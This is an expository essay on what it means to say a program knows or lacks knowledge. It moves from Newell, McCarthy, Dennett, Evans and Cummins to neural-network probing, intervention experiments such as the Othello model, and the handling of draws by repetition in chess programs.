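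All three explanations make the meal rational, so the meal gives no reason to choose between them. Dietterich points out that this is built into the method, because an observer who selects the knowledge to fit the behaviour will always find that it predicts that behaviour after the fact. To test an ascription, the observer has to predict something new. If Garfield notices lasagna across the room, the hunger explanation predicts that he will go and eat it, while the fear of an exploding refrigerator gives him no reason to. If he has just had a large dinner, only the wish to gain weight would lead him to eat more.

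A defender of the explosion theory could add that Garfield thinks plates of lasagna explode too. Dietterich would rule this out because the observer's own knowledge makes such beliefs implausible. We all do this, though it means inferring what a cat believes partly from what we believe ourselves, and we might be wrong about a cat whose unusual history has made it afraid of the refrigerator.

McCarthy tried to state more exactly what makes an ascription good. He judged a whole set of beliefs at once, by conditions that he called a second-order definition. He wanted the set to be a good account of a machine's beliefs in a given world, even if those beliefs were false. The set should include obvious consequences of its beliefs and be as consistent as possible. New beliefs should come from observation, from what the machine has been told, or by plausible inference from old ones. As much of the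 machine's behaviour as possible should serve the goals we ascribe to it. If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe a goal that involves lying. If one set contains only some of the beliefs in another but accounts for just as much, the smaller set is better, so we should ascribe no beliefs to stones.

More than one *B* may still meet these conditions. McCarthy's rule for a single belief was that a machine believes *p* in state *s* provided that every reasonably good account agrees:

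*M* believes *p* in *s* if *B*(*s*, *p*) holds for every reasonably good *B*

The rule gives a sensible result for Garfield. The hunger, weight gain and explosion explanations all require him to believe that he can open the refrigerator and consume what is inside, so we can ascribe that belief without choosing between them. The explosion theory fits McCarthy's conditions poorly, since nothing Garfield has seen or been told would have given him the idea. The preference for fewer beliefs also counts against it, though the exact version of that preference applies only when one set of beliefs contains the other.

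McCarthy expected these conditions to leave little ambiguity in practice, and compared the task to solving a cryptogram. A solver never proves that the solution is unique, yet two different sensible solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. He also said that if quite different ascriptions often worked equally well, we would notice it in dealing with our acquaintances. This is less reassuring about programs than about acquaintances, who are built much as we are and want many of the same things. We can use our own minds to fill in much of what an acquaintance's behaviour leaves open, but we can do less of that with a program.

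Behaviour can also mislead an observer about what an agent lacks. Dietterich notes that an observer has no need to ascribe knowledge of actions that the agent could have taken but did not. A cat that knows about two full refrigerators and opens one looks just like a cat that knows about only one. Similarly, if a program contains two contradictory items but only one affects its action, the observer will ascribe consistent knowledge to it. A failed prediction doesn't reliably show what an agent lacks either. If the observer predicts the cat's actions using STRIPS, a planning program from the early 1970s, the prediction may be wrong whatever the cat knows, because STRIPS cannot construct some plans and can get caught in endless loops.

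An observer can look inside a program, unlike a cat. McCarthy preferred to define mental qualities by inner states rather than behaviour, because one mental quality can prevent another from having any effect. For example, I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. Dietterich agrees that a programmer can learn something from inspecting the data structures, which in a well-designed program read much like statements of what it knows. But he warns against "pretend it's English", the charge that Hayes made against Schank's diagrams. Dietterich traces the problem to a paper by Drew McDermott, another AI researcher.

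### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), McDermott complained that his colleagues were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead, and see whether he could convince himself or anybody else that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. Another of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. He thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and proposed the duller "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

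The computer makes no use of the English meaning of a name. If a programmer replaces TOO-COLD with G2 everywhere in a thermostat's code, the thermostat works as before. An engineer who had never seen the old name could still work out what G2 was for, because the program sets it when the sensor reading falls below the target and then turns on the heat. McCarthy's ascription therefore still holds after the renaming, because he had always taken its words to belong to our language rather than to the program.

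Suppose a program stores the entry (LOVES JOHN MARY) and prints it on request. If we rename the symbols, the entry becomes (G7 G8 G9). Nothing in the program now suggests love or people, and the entry could just as well record that one town lies north of another. If the program also used the entry to infer that John will be upset when Mary leaves, and that he probably knows her address, its meaning would be more constrained. A rich enough set of such connections would rule out the interpretation about towns, although an observer might still find some other subject that fitted.

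The test can be unfair if the programmer applies it to everything. Users of a database of French history, for example, type "Napoleon" and read "1815" on the screen. They need those words to use the database, so replacing them would break it for them. McDermott's advice makes most sense for names inside the program, which only programmers read.

Nobody chose names for the billions of numbers in a language model, so in one way a trained model already fits McDermott's advice. But its output is in English, and people read it with all the understanding they bring to each other's sentences. The temptation to read too much into a program now comes from its output rather than from the names in its code.

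### Do language models know things?

Murray Shanahan, who works at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, addressed this temptation in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A bare language model predicts what is likely to follow a piece of text. If we give it the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it may well respond "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, we have really asked it which words are likely to follow these ones, given the statistics of a vast amount of human writing, rather than who first walked on the Moon. He distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda.

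Shanahan did not object to the intentional stance itself. Saying that a phone thinks we are in the car park does no harm, because nobody takes it seriously enough to reason with the phone. Language models are so fluent that users may take such descriptions of them seriously. He was cautious mainly because a bare model cannot check its words against the world and revise them, and the ability to do so is a large part of what we mean when we say that a person believes something. He accepted that words like "believes" become more apt when a model is part of a larger system with access to the world.

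Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They hold that models such as ChatGPT have knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense, and they set consciousness aside as a separate matter. They start from what anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, and then argue from ordinary connections between mental capacities. Answering a question implies knowing something, and knowing it implies believing it. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, because a person is in some sense just a lot of cells exchanging chemicals, and we do not conclude that people know nothing. They also argue that making false statements does not rule out being a thinker, since people get things wrong too.

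I expect Shanahan would object to the first step. Someone who doubts that a model knows anything will also doubt that it answers questions, and will say that it produces text that would be an answer if a person had written it. Cappelen and Dever defend the ordinary description against the charge that it is only metaphor, but the rest of the argument depends on that defence succeeding.

In Newell's terms, "it predicts the next word" describes what the model computes, and "it knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" describes it at the knowledge level. Both could be true of the same model, just as a calculator both moves electrons and adds. Which description is better depends partly on what else the model does. A model that knows where Burundi is should also be able to say that Rwanda is to the north of it, plan a drive between the two, and identify the error in a map that has them the wrong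 way round. If it can complete the one sentence but do none of these things, then by McCarthy's preference for economy we should say only that it has learnt which word follows a phrase, since that accounts for everything it does.

But success on all these tasks would not fully answer Shanahan, because he was also asking what connects the model's words to Burundi. Newell admitted that the knowledge level assumes knowledge is about something without explaining how, and he left the explanation to the symbol level and the levels below it. A defender of language models could reply that people with experience of the world wrote the training text, and that much of the world's structure has reached the models through it. Engineers also now commonly connect models to search engines and tools that run code, so a system can check at least some of its statements. These additions address part of Shanahan's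 concern about the bare model, but somebody would still have to find out whether the system had checked any particular statement.

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers treats the question more as a research programme. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler, because that is mainly how we explain one another. He sets them the task of "thought logging", building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. It would draw on the system's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

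We would learn much more from such a log than from watching Garfield eat. The log would have to record more than the topics a network represents, since a model that represents Burundi might believe a statement about it, doubt it, or be writing fiction. Two logs could also describe a model differently but predict the same output, as our explanations of Garfield did. To choose between them, a researcher would have to show which internal states produce the output and how the output changes when those states do.

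## Must the knowledge be found in an identifiable part of the program?

According to Newell, someone who explains a step by saying that the theorem prover knows the distributive law is claiming, in part, that the program contains a structure they view as holding the law. He did not specify what such a structure must be like. A rule in a file clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a pattern spread over a million numbers does, or a regular behavior produced by several routines working together. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much an engineer has to find before agreeing that the program knows something.

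### Parts that observers can read

Brian Cantwell Smith, one of the two researchers behind the questionnaire on knowledge representation, gave the most demanding answer in his doctoral thesis at MIT. Rapaport (2004) reproduces two versions of it in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. According to one, every intelligent machine has parts that outside observers naturally take to state the knowledge the machine exhibits, and these parts play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing its behaviour, however observers interpret them.

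"Formal" here means that the machine reacts only to the shape of the parts. A theorem prover replaces the marks *a*(*b* + *c*) with other marks, and would do so even if nobody had ever interpreted them as multiplication. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Smith (1982) made the same separation more generally. He analysed what a symbol stands for independently of the behaviour it causes, so that he could then relate the two.

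A part can meet either condition without the other. A reader can find the law in a programmer's comment such as "multiply out the brackets here", but the comment has no effect on how the program runs. The prover can't run without its power supply, but nobody would read the power supply as a statement of anything. A rule that the prover looks up and applies meets both conditions. It also satisfies Newell's wording if it helped to select the step in question.

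Newell required less than this. On his account, the co-articulation table could hold K even if no observer would naturally read it as a set of statements. Smith's hypothesis is also a claim about all intelligent machines, so a single one without readable parts would refute it. Trained neural networks are the obvious candidates, since their weights look like just numbers. But better instruments might make their parts readable, so a defender of the hypothesis could ask critics to wait.

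### Two speakers of a small language

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem because people use rules they cannot state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example from W. V. Quine, in which the boys at two Danish schools learn English from different systems of grammar. The two systems allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

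Jerry Fodor proposed finding out what someone knows by building a machine that simulates them. He argued that if the best simulation of Ruth snapping her fingers runs through a list of instructions, then Ruth tacitly knows those instructions, because similar effects usually have similar causes. Quine's boys are a problem for this proposal, because a robot with one of the grammars would sound like the boys from both schools but would be the wrong model for half of them. For Fodor's proposal to work, the best simulation would have to reproduce more than the boys' sentences.

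In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* refers to John and *F* means bald, *Fa* means that John is bald.

*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) compares two theories of this language. One lists what each of the hundred sentences means. The other has twenty-one axioms: ten for what the names refer to, ten for what the predicates are true of, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Both theories give the same meaning for each sentence.

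Suppose one speaker has a hundred separate dispositions, one for each sentence, and another has twenty, one for each word. Evans used "disposition" to mean the underlying state that causes a pattern of behaviour, as well as the pattern itself. When the first speaker hears *Fa*, a single state produces the thought that John is bald, and that state does nothing else. In the second speaker, two states produce the thought, one for *F* and one for *a*, and each also helps the speaker understand nine other sentences.

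We could not tell these speakers apart in conversation, but they learn differently. Suppose we add an eleventh name, *k*, for Kate, and teach both speakers that *Fk* means Kate is bald. The speaker with a state for each word can now understand *Gk*, *Hk* and the rest without being taught them. The other speaker has learnt only *Fk* and must be taught the other nine sentences about Kate one by one.

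They also lose sentences in different patterns. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, points out that a speaker who knows the language word by word and forgets what one name refers to loses all ten sentences that contain it. Someone who has learnt the sentences one at a time would not show this pattern. If they lost ten of the hundred at random, the chance that all ten would share a name is about one in 1.7 trillion.

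This calculation assumes that the losses are independent. If the first speaker's brain stored all the sentences about John side by side, a single injury could destroy them together, which would look just like the loss of a word. An investigator would then have to rely on the learning test. The two kinds of evidence fail in different circumstances, so both are worth collecting.

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a requirement of common causes. If a theory derives the meanings of ten sentences from one axiom, then a speaker who knows that theory must have a single state that is part of the causal explanation of how they understand all ten. Davies also looked at how speakers revise what they know. If the second speaker finds out that *a* refers to James rather than John, that one correction should change how they understand ten sentences.

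Wright noticed that Evans had counted twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms. The theory needs the axiom about combining names with predicates, but that axiom has no state of its own, because anyone with the other twenty states already combines words correctly. A separate state for it could, however, explain the kind of evidence Davies draws from revision. If the meaning of combination changed, for example so that every sentence denied what it used to assert, a speaker with a separate state for combining could adapt by altering that one state, while a speaker with the rule built into each predicate would have to alter ten.

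### What the common cause is about

Evans did not think the states for words were beliefs. A rat that has been sick after eating something may avoid that food afterwards, and we might say the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief can use it in many ways, such as keeping their children away from the food, feeding it to an enemy, or taking a little every day in the hope of becoming immune. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food. Evans thought a speaker's state for the name *a* was similarly limited, since it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing *a*.

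Newell uses "knowledge" more loosely and could say that both the rat and the speaker have it as long as the principle of rationality predicts what they do. But Wright had a further objection that also applies to programs. Suppose we have found a single state that helps a speaker understand all the sentences about John. We could record this by listing the hundred meanings and adding that state seven is involved in understanding ten of them. Wright asked what entitles us to the further claim that state seven is the knowledge that *a* refers to John.

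Williams describes a construction that makes this question harder. In one theory of a language, "Asa" refers to Asa and "Beth" refers to Beth. A second theory swaps the two referents and changes the predicates to compensate, so that "runs" is true of Beth if Asa runs, true of Asa if Beth runs, and true of anyone else if they run. "Asa runs" is still true exactly when Asa runs. Both theories have one axiom for each name and one for each predicate, so they also predict the same patterns of learning and loss. Evans's evidence can show that the speaker has a part that serves all the sentences about Asa, but not which of the two theories describes that part.

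Evans's test therefore provides the structure that Newell's wording requires, while the observer decides what to view it as holding. Few people would choose the swapped theory when the ordinary one is simpler, so this decision is less arbitrary than it sounds. An engineer may also get better evidence from a robot than from sentences. If the state for "Asa" is active whenever the camera points at Asa, and the robot uses that state to steer towards her, the swapped theory is much harder to defend.

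Wright preferred a looser connection between a theory and its physical basis. In his example, a theorist could write a program that uses what a homing pigeon can sense to work out which way it should fly, and a biologist could then investigate how the bird embodies the program. Wright saw no reason to expect exactly one physical state for each axiom. He admitted that somebody still had to explain what "embody" meant.

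To make a program faster, a compiler may copy a short rule into the fifty places that use it. Damaging one copy causes mistakes in only one place, so by Evans's test the program has fifty separate pieces of knowledge. The programmer, who wrote the rule once, would say it has one. Both counts have some basis, because the source code contains a single rule and the running program contains fifty separate causes.

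### The queen that comes out early

Dennett described a chess program that can be said to think something, although no identifiable part of it seems to hold that thought. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with the passage, in which the designer of one chess program complains about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description is useful to an opponent, who can usually gain time by chasing the queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program amounts to the statement that it should get its queen out early, and the habit emerges from computations about other things.

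Cummins identified several different ways such a program might work inside. In the simplest, a general rule makes the program bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the program, while running, constructs the goal of deploying the queen. Cummins set this case aside because the goal would still be stored explicitly, though only temporarily.

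In another version, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and goes on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move for the others. This should delay the queen's first move, but the designer wrote the scoring routine for the later stages of the game, and it favours aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program rejects the other pieces' moves and considers the queen much too soon.

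The program's habit of moving its queen early could also depend on the other player. Suppose the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents respond in a way that leaves only the queen able to protect the knights. Cummins thought it would then be misleading to say the program believes in moving its queen early. If anyone has the goal of bringing the queen out early, it is the opponent. Against beginners, who would not find the right replies, the same program might leave its queen in place.

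Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denied that such a program would believe that the queen should be deployed early, even though this looks like the clearest case of all and seems to satisfy both of Smith's conditions. He argued that a program executes its instructions without representing them. The program's text may be on a disk, but it is data for the interpreter, the separate program that runs it. On his view, a belief must represent the world, be available to the system as a premise for reasoning, and be open to revision in light of evidence.

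He compared two ways of repairing appliances. An expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". A novice believes that an appliance won't start unless it is plugged in, and has to infer that checking the plug is a good idea. The novice is slower but can use the belief for other purposes, such as making sure that a child can't start the food mixer, whereas the expert's rule alone has only one use. Evans made the same point about the rat. Newell, who also counted procedures as knowledge, would have said that both repairers know something about plugs.

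The program with the badly adjusted scoring routine satisfies Newell's wording if we may count any parts that jointly produce a habit as a structure. The scoring routine and the order of the pieces would then together hold the "knowledge" that the queen should come out early. Newell even remarked that one can describe a representation entirely by what its reading and writing procedures do, so that the data structure becomes "a mythical story we tell ourselves". But if any such combination counts, every habit has its structure, and mentioning the structure adds nothing to the report of the habit.

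The program moved its queen because that move scored highest, not because of any judgement about early queen moves. The designer's remark therefore predicts the program's play well but doesn't explain it in the way Newell described. A programmer trying to fix the program will find the fault by asking why the other moves scored so badly, not by taking the remark literally and searching for a rule about queens.

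### States without sentences

In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who were working on robots at SRI International in California, offered a definition of knowledge that doesn't mention statements at all. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), they treated a robot as a situated automaton, a machine whose states are correlated with the states of its surroundings. The definition, in outline, is:

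A machine in state *v* knows K if K is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state *v*

Cummins gives a relevant example, although he was making a different point. A program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply, so whenever it is checking the capacitors, the power supply is all right. The program's position in its instructions carries this information, so it doesn't need to store the sentence "the power supply is OK". Programmers constantly rely on position in this way.

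The definition lets designers use sentences to reason about a robot without storing those sentences in it. For example, a designer may prove that a certain wire has a high voltage only when there is an obstacle ahead, and connect that wire to the brakes. The finished circuit contains no statement about obstacles. Such a robot would have satisfied Brooks's wish to do without stored statements, and its designers could still say exactly what it knew.

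But the definition sets a stricter standard of truth than Newell did. A state that sometimes occurs when K is false is not knowledge of K, even when K is true. If the power supply can fail just after the program checks it, the program never knows that the supply is working. Designers avoid this result by deciding which situations count as possible, and they normally exclude broken wires and sudden failures. What the machine knows therefore depends partly on which situations the designer excludes.

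In another respect this is the weakest of the four answers, because the state doesn't have to do anything. If we cut the wire to the brakes, the end connected to the sensor still has a high voltage only when there is an obstacle, so by this definition the robot still knows about it. Flint's rock could qualify for the same reason. Newell's design-time saying covers the cut wire, since a process could use its voltage to select actions, but his explanatory saying doesn't, because the wire no longer contributes to anything the robot does.

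### Reading a neural network

A trained network has no designer who can say what each of its states means. It consists of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. To find out whether a layer contains some piece of information, researchers commonly run the network on thousands of inputs for which they already know the right answer and record the activations at that layer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from those activations, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new inputs, either it has found the information in the activations or it has computed the answer itself.

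McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test a chess program that had learnt by playing against itself for a broad range of concepts that human players use. They showed when in training each concept appeared and in which part of the network. Dennett's designer lacked this kind of evidence. But it is still evidence about what a probe can extract, and the probe may supply some of the knowledge itself, just as the blank multiplication grid "held" the products only because the process reading it could multiply.

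John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose that a probe can tell from a language model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang made up a second task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a label at random and kept to it, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. The model cannot have learnt these labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe that gets them right must have memorised them itself. The measure they proposed is

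selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They found that a larger probe could be about as accurate as a simple one on the real task but far less selective. The larger probe's success is weaker evidence about the model, because the probe could have learnt much of the real task the same way it learnt the random labels. High selectivity makes this less likely, but it does not show that the model uses the information, since the cut brake wire would also pass the test easily.

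### Changing the state

A well-known experiment from 2022 went on to test whether a program uses the information found inside it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins, David Bau and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello, in which players take turns to place discs and turn over their opponent's. The model had eight layers and learnt from about 20 million randomly generated games. Its training data included only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, it chose an illegal next move about 0.01 per cent of the time.

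Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict, for each square, whether it was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. On a copy of the model with random weights, the error was 26.2 per cent, so the probes themselves were not computing the board from the moves.

Next they altered the model's activations until the probe reported a different board, for example one on which a particular disc had changed colour. If the model was using this information, its next moves should be legal on the altered board. In a thousand such cases, they counted as errors the legal moves that the model missed and the illegal moves it included. Judged against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, which a memory of earlier games would not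 explain.

This corresponds to changing the entry for 7 × 8 to 54 and seeing the program print 54. It satisfies Newell's explanatory wording about as well as a system that nobody designed could. The structure is a pattern of activations that nobody could have read as a board without a probe. Researchers also had to find categories that suited the network rather than their own. Simple linear probes had done poorly at classifying discs as black or white, but in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such probes did well at classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

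In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, how well a probe could find a property was a poor guide to how much worse the model predicted missing words without it. Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues showed this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by removing information from the model's activations. To remove parts of speech, for instance, they found the directions that a linear probe used to tell nouns from verbs, deleted them, and repeated the process until no linear probe could tell them apart. They then measured how much worse BERT's predictions became, and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

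In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets conditions for saying that part of a network represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the rest of the network must use the information, and the part must be able to be wrong. The last condition excludes situated automata as Rosenschein and Kaelbling defined them, because their states cannot be mistaken. It is consistent with Newell's view that a program can know something false. The altered Othello boards also meet the condition, because the model then chose moves for a position that was not the real one.

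Information can affect a network's preferences for most of the computation without determining what it does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a chess position in which a network could force checkmate in two moves by giving up its queen. In a layer-by-layer analysis of the network's preferred move, the queen sacrifice is ahead from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability is about 57 per cent, but a safer pawn move narrowly overtakes it in the final layer. It would be wrong to say that the winning move was missing, but knowledge of the checkmate can't explain why the network played the pawn move. This evidence comes from reading the layers in a single position, and finding out what in the last layer changed the choice would take an intervention.

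Researchers have since made such interventions in much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found one group of internal features associated with Texas and another associated with naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

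This resembles Evans's second speaker, who combines a state for the name with a state for the predicate. One internal state represents the place and another represents the question about it, and changing the place changes the answer to fit the question. A model that had only stored "Dallas" with "Austin" would have had no representation of Texas to replace. The match is imperfect because Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the one through Texas. A model can evidently resemble both of Evans's speakers at once, and damage to one route might then leave the answer unchanged.

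Lindsey and colleagues trained a second, more readable network to imitate the original model, used it to find their features, and then confirmed those features by intervening in the original. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the others, an observer can still ascribe knowledge to the model and predict its answers, but cannot yet identify the structure that would make the ascription an explanation in Newell's sense.

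## What does "it cannot do A because it lacks K" claim?

An engineer can explain a program's success by finding the structure that produced it, but there is no such structure to find when a program is said to fail because it lacks K. Failing to find K in the program is only weak evidence that K is missing, because K may take a form that nobody recognises, as the board did in the Othello model until Li and colleagues found a way to read it. Newell therefore analysed this third saying by what the program could do. He thought it was perhaps the most revealing of the three.

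### Three claims in one sentence

According to Newell, someone who says that a program can't do A because it lacks K means that no amount of processing, by its present processes on its present data, could lead it to select A. The speaker also presupposes that the principle of rationality would lead the program to select A if it had K, and that it could not select A without K.

Let *C*(*P*, *D*) be the set of actions that the program's present processes *P* could select from its present data *D* with unlimited time and memory. Let *B* be what the program already knows, and let *S*(*G* | *X*) be the set of actions that lead to its goal *G* according to knowledge *X*. The saying then makes three claims:

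More processing would not help: *A* ∉ *C*(*P*, *D*)

K would help: *A* ∈ *S*(*G* | *B* + *K*)

Nothing else would help: if *A* ∈ *S*(*G* | *B* + *X*), then *X* includes *K*

The claim about processing concerns the program, and an engineer can investigate it without any idea of what K might be. The other two claims are mainly about the task. To check them, the engineer has to work out what the rules of chess allow and which facts would single out A, although the answers also depend on the program's goals and what it already knows. Without these two claims, the speaker could say that the program can't do A but couldn't explain why.

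The claim "it cannot do A because it lacks K" can be false even when the program lacks K and cannot do A. Suppose a chess program is a rook ahead, but the opposing queen can check its king forever. The program can stop the checks only by giving up its own queen, which would lose the game. It does not know about draws by repetition, and it cannot avoid one here. But a program that did know about them would also accept the draw, so the missing knowledge does not explain the result. If the program were losing, this knowledge would even lead it to aim for a draw.

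Newell's wording is about selecting A, and in his theory an agent may select an action that its body cannot carry out. A chess robot that chooses the right move and then drops the piece has a fault, but it does not lack knowledge of chess.

### A tie and a missed combination

Newell's example was the chess program that doesn't know about repetition. A conventional program chooses a move by searching. It tries each of its legal moves, each possible reply, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches. It works backwards from these scores on the assumption that each player will choose their best line.

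Suppose the program is a queen ahead and is choosing between two moves. One, *r*, returns to a position that has already occurred twice, so the opponent will claim a draw. The other, *n*, leads to a new position. The correct score for *r* is 0, but the program never scores a repeated position as a draw. It scores the pieces and their placement instead. Its queen would be slightly better placed after *r*, so it gives *r* 9.1 and *n* 8.9. It plays *r* and draws a game it could have won.

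Searching further does not correct the mistake. The program would examine how play might continue after *r*, although the game would already be over, and would find that it was still a queen ahead or even giving checkmate. If it could follow every line to the end and counted all wins as equal, it would conclude that *r* and *n* both win, and might choose *n* by luck. So the claim is true only if A is "prefer *n* to *r*", which the program can't do however long it searches.

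*A New Approach to Draw Detection by Move Repetition in Computer Chess* describes how a program called Axon detects repetition. As Axon searches, it keeps a list of the moves leading to the position it is examining. A routine called PERPETUAL reads the list backwards and stops at the first irreversible move, such as a capture, because no position from before that move can recur. If the moves cancel out, so that every piece is back where it was, the routine reports a repetition. A program with this routine can score *r* as 0 and choose *n*.

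A chess program can also fail to win because it misses a combination, a forced sequence of moves that often begins with a sacrifice. Suppose the combination pays off only after ten half-moves, five by each player. With about 35 legal moves in each position, there are

35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵

possible lines. A program that examined all of them at 100 million a second would take 319 days. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, put the average at roughly 30 legal moves, which would reduce the time to 68 days. Real programs also skip lines that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case, this technique, called alpha-beta pruning, leaves about 10⁸ lines even at 35 moves a position, or about one second's work, and gives the same answer.

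The rules of chess and the program's scoring method already determine that answer. If only the clock stops the search, A belongs to *C*(*P*, *D*), and by Newell's criterion the program lacks processing, not knowledge. A faster computer would help it find the combination but not avoid the tie, though someone watching the two games might see little difference, since the program won neither.

Knowledge could help with the combination too. A programmer might store a common pattern, in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces and then checkmates with a knight. The program could then find the combination without a deep search. So if a program improves when a programmer adds knowledge, this does not show that it lacked knowledge in Newell's sense, because more time might have had the same effect.

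### Other ways to avoid the tie

The claim that nothing except K would help is the hardest to defend, even in Newell's own example. Suppose a programmer adds the rule "don't move a piece back to the square it has just left". This would prevent many draws by repetition, since many happen because both players move a piece back and forth. But the rule doesn't refer to repeated positions, and the programmer may have added it only because shuffling pieces wastes time.

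Newell might reply that the programmer has still given the program knowledge, as he expected whenever someone successfully rearranged a program. Even if so, the added knowledge is not K. K was knowledge of repetition, which the program still lacks after the repair. And even if the added knowledge prevents the tie, that doesn't show that the program tied because it lacked that knowledge.

Speakers could defend the claim by making K vaguer. If K means "something about which moves lead to ties", the new rule might count as part of K, and it would be hard to think of a remedy that wouldn't. But a programmer would then learn from the claim only that the program needs something to make it avoid the tie.

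It would be better to call knowledge of repetition one of several remedies than the only one. We can still have reasons to prefer it. The rule against shuffling fails if each king walks round a triangle of three squares, because the position then recurs without either player reversing a move. The rule also forbids some good moves, because a piece sometimes needs to go back. And when the program is losing, the rule could stop it from repeating moves to get a draw, whereas knowledge of repetition would help it do so. If the program misses draws when it is losing and also stumbles into them when it is winning, its ignorance of repetition accounts for both failures.

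A preference for quick wins would also avoid the tie. Let *d* be the fewest moves in which the winning player can force checkmate. If that player always chooses the quickest win, *d* falls with every move, and since each position has only one value of *d*, no position can occur twice. This argument ignores the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) keeps that rule and shows that any player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position. It concludes that the result of perfect play is the same with or without draws by repetition.

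So a player who can force a win never strictly needs to know about repetition. This also affects the claim about processing, because a program that already preferred quicker wins could, with unlimited time for every move, win from a winning position without ever repeating it. It would have to play this way before any position had come up twice, since the quickest win from a later point might begin with *r*. Newell's example therefore works for a program that counts all wins as equal but is doubtful for one that prefers quick wins, even though both might fail to win the same game when they can search only a few moves ahead.

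### A network that sees only the board

Ruoss, Delétang and their colleagues at Google DeepMind built a modern chess player with a similar weakness. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to make about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the estimate from a description of the position and a proposed move. To play, the network scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest score, without searching ahead.

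The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but a much lower 2299 against other programs there. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, many of which are combinations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) still uses it as the example of a strong chess player that does not search.

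The network's input describes the pieces on the board, whose turn it is, and details such as which players may still castle. It does not include the earlier moves. Suppose two games reach the same position, and one of the available moves leads to a position that has never occurred in the first game but has already occurred twice in the second. The network receives the same input in both games, so it gives each move the same score in both. It therefore cannot choose that move in the first game, where it wins, and avoid it in the second, where it draws by repetition.

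The description does include the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, which the network needs for the fifty-move rule. A position cannot recur after a capture or pawn move, and each return to it takes at least four half-moves, so a count below eight means that the current position has not occurred three times. The network could in principle learn to use this. When the count is eight or more, the input doesn't show whether the position has occurred before.

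Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this outside the network. Before the player makes a move, ordinary code checks whether the move would complete a threefold repetition. If so, the code replaces the network's estimate for that move with 50 per cent, the value of a draw. For example, if the network gives a repeating move 97 per cent and another move 94 per cent, the player chooses the other move. If every other move has less than a 50 per cent chance of winning, the player takes the draw.

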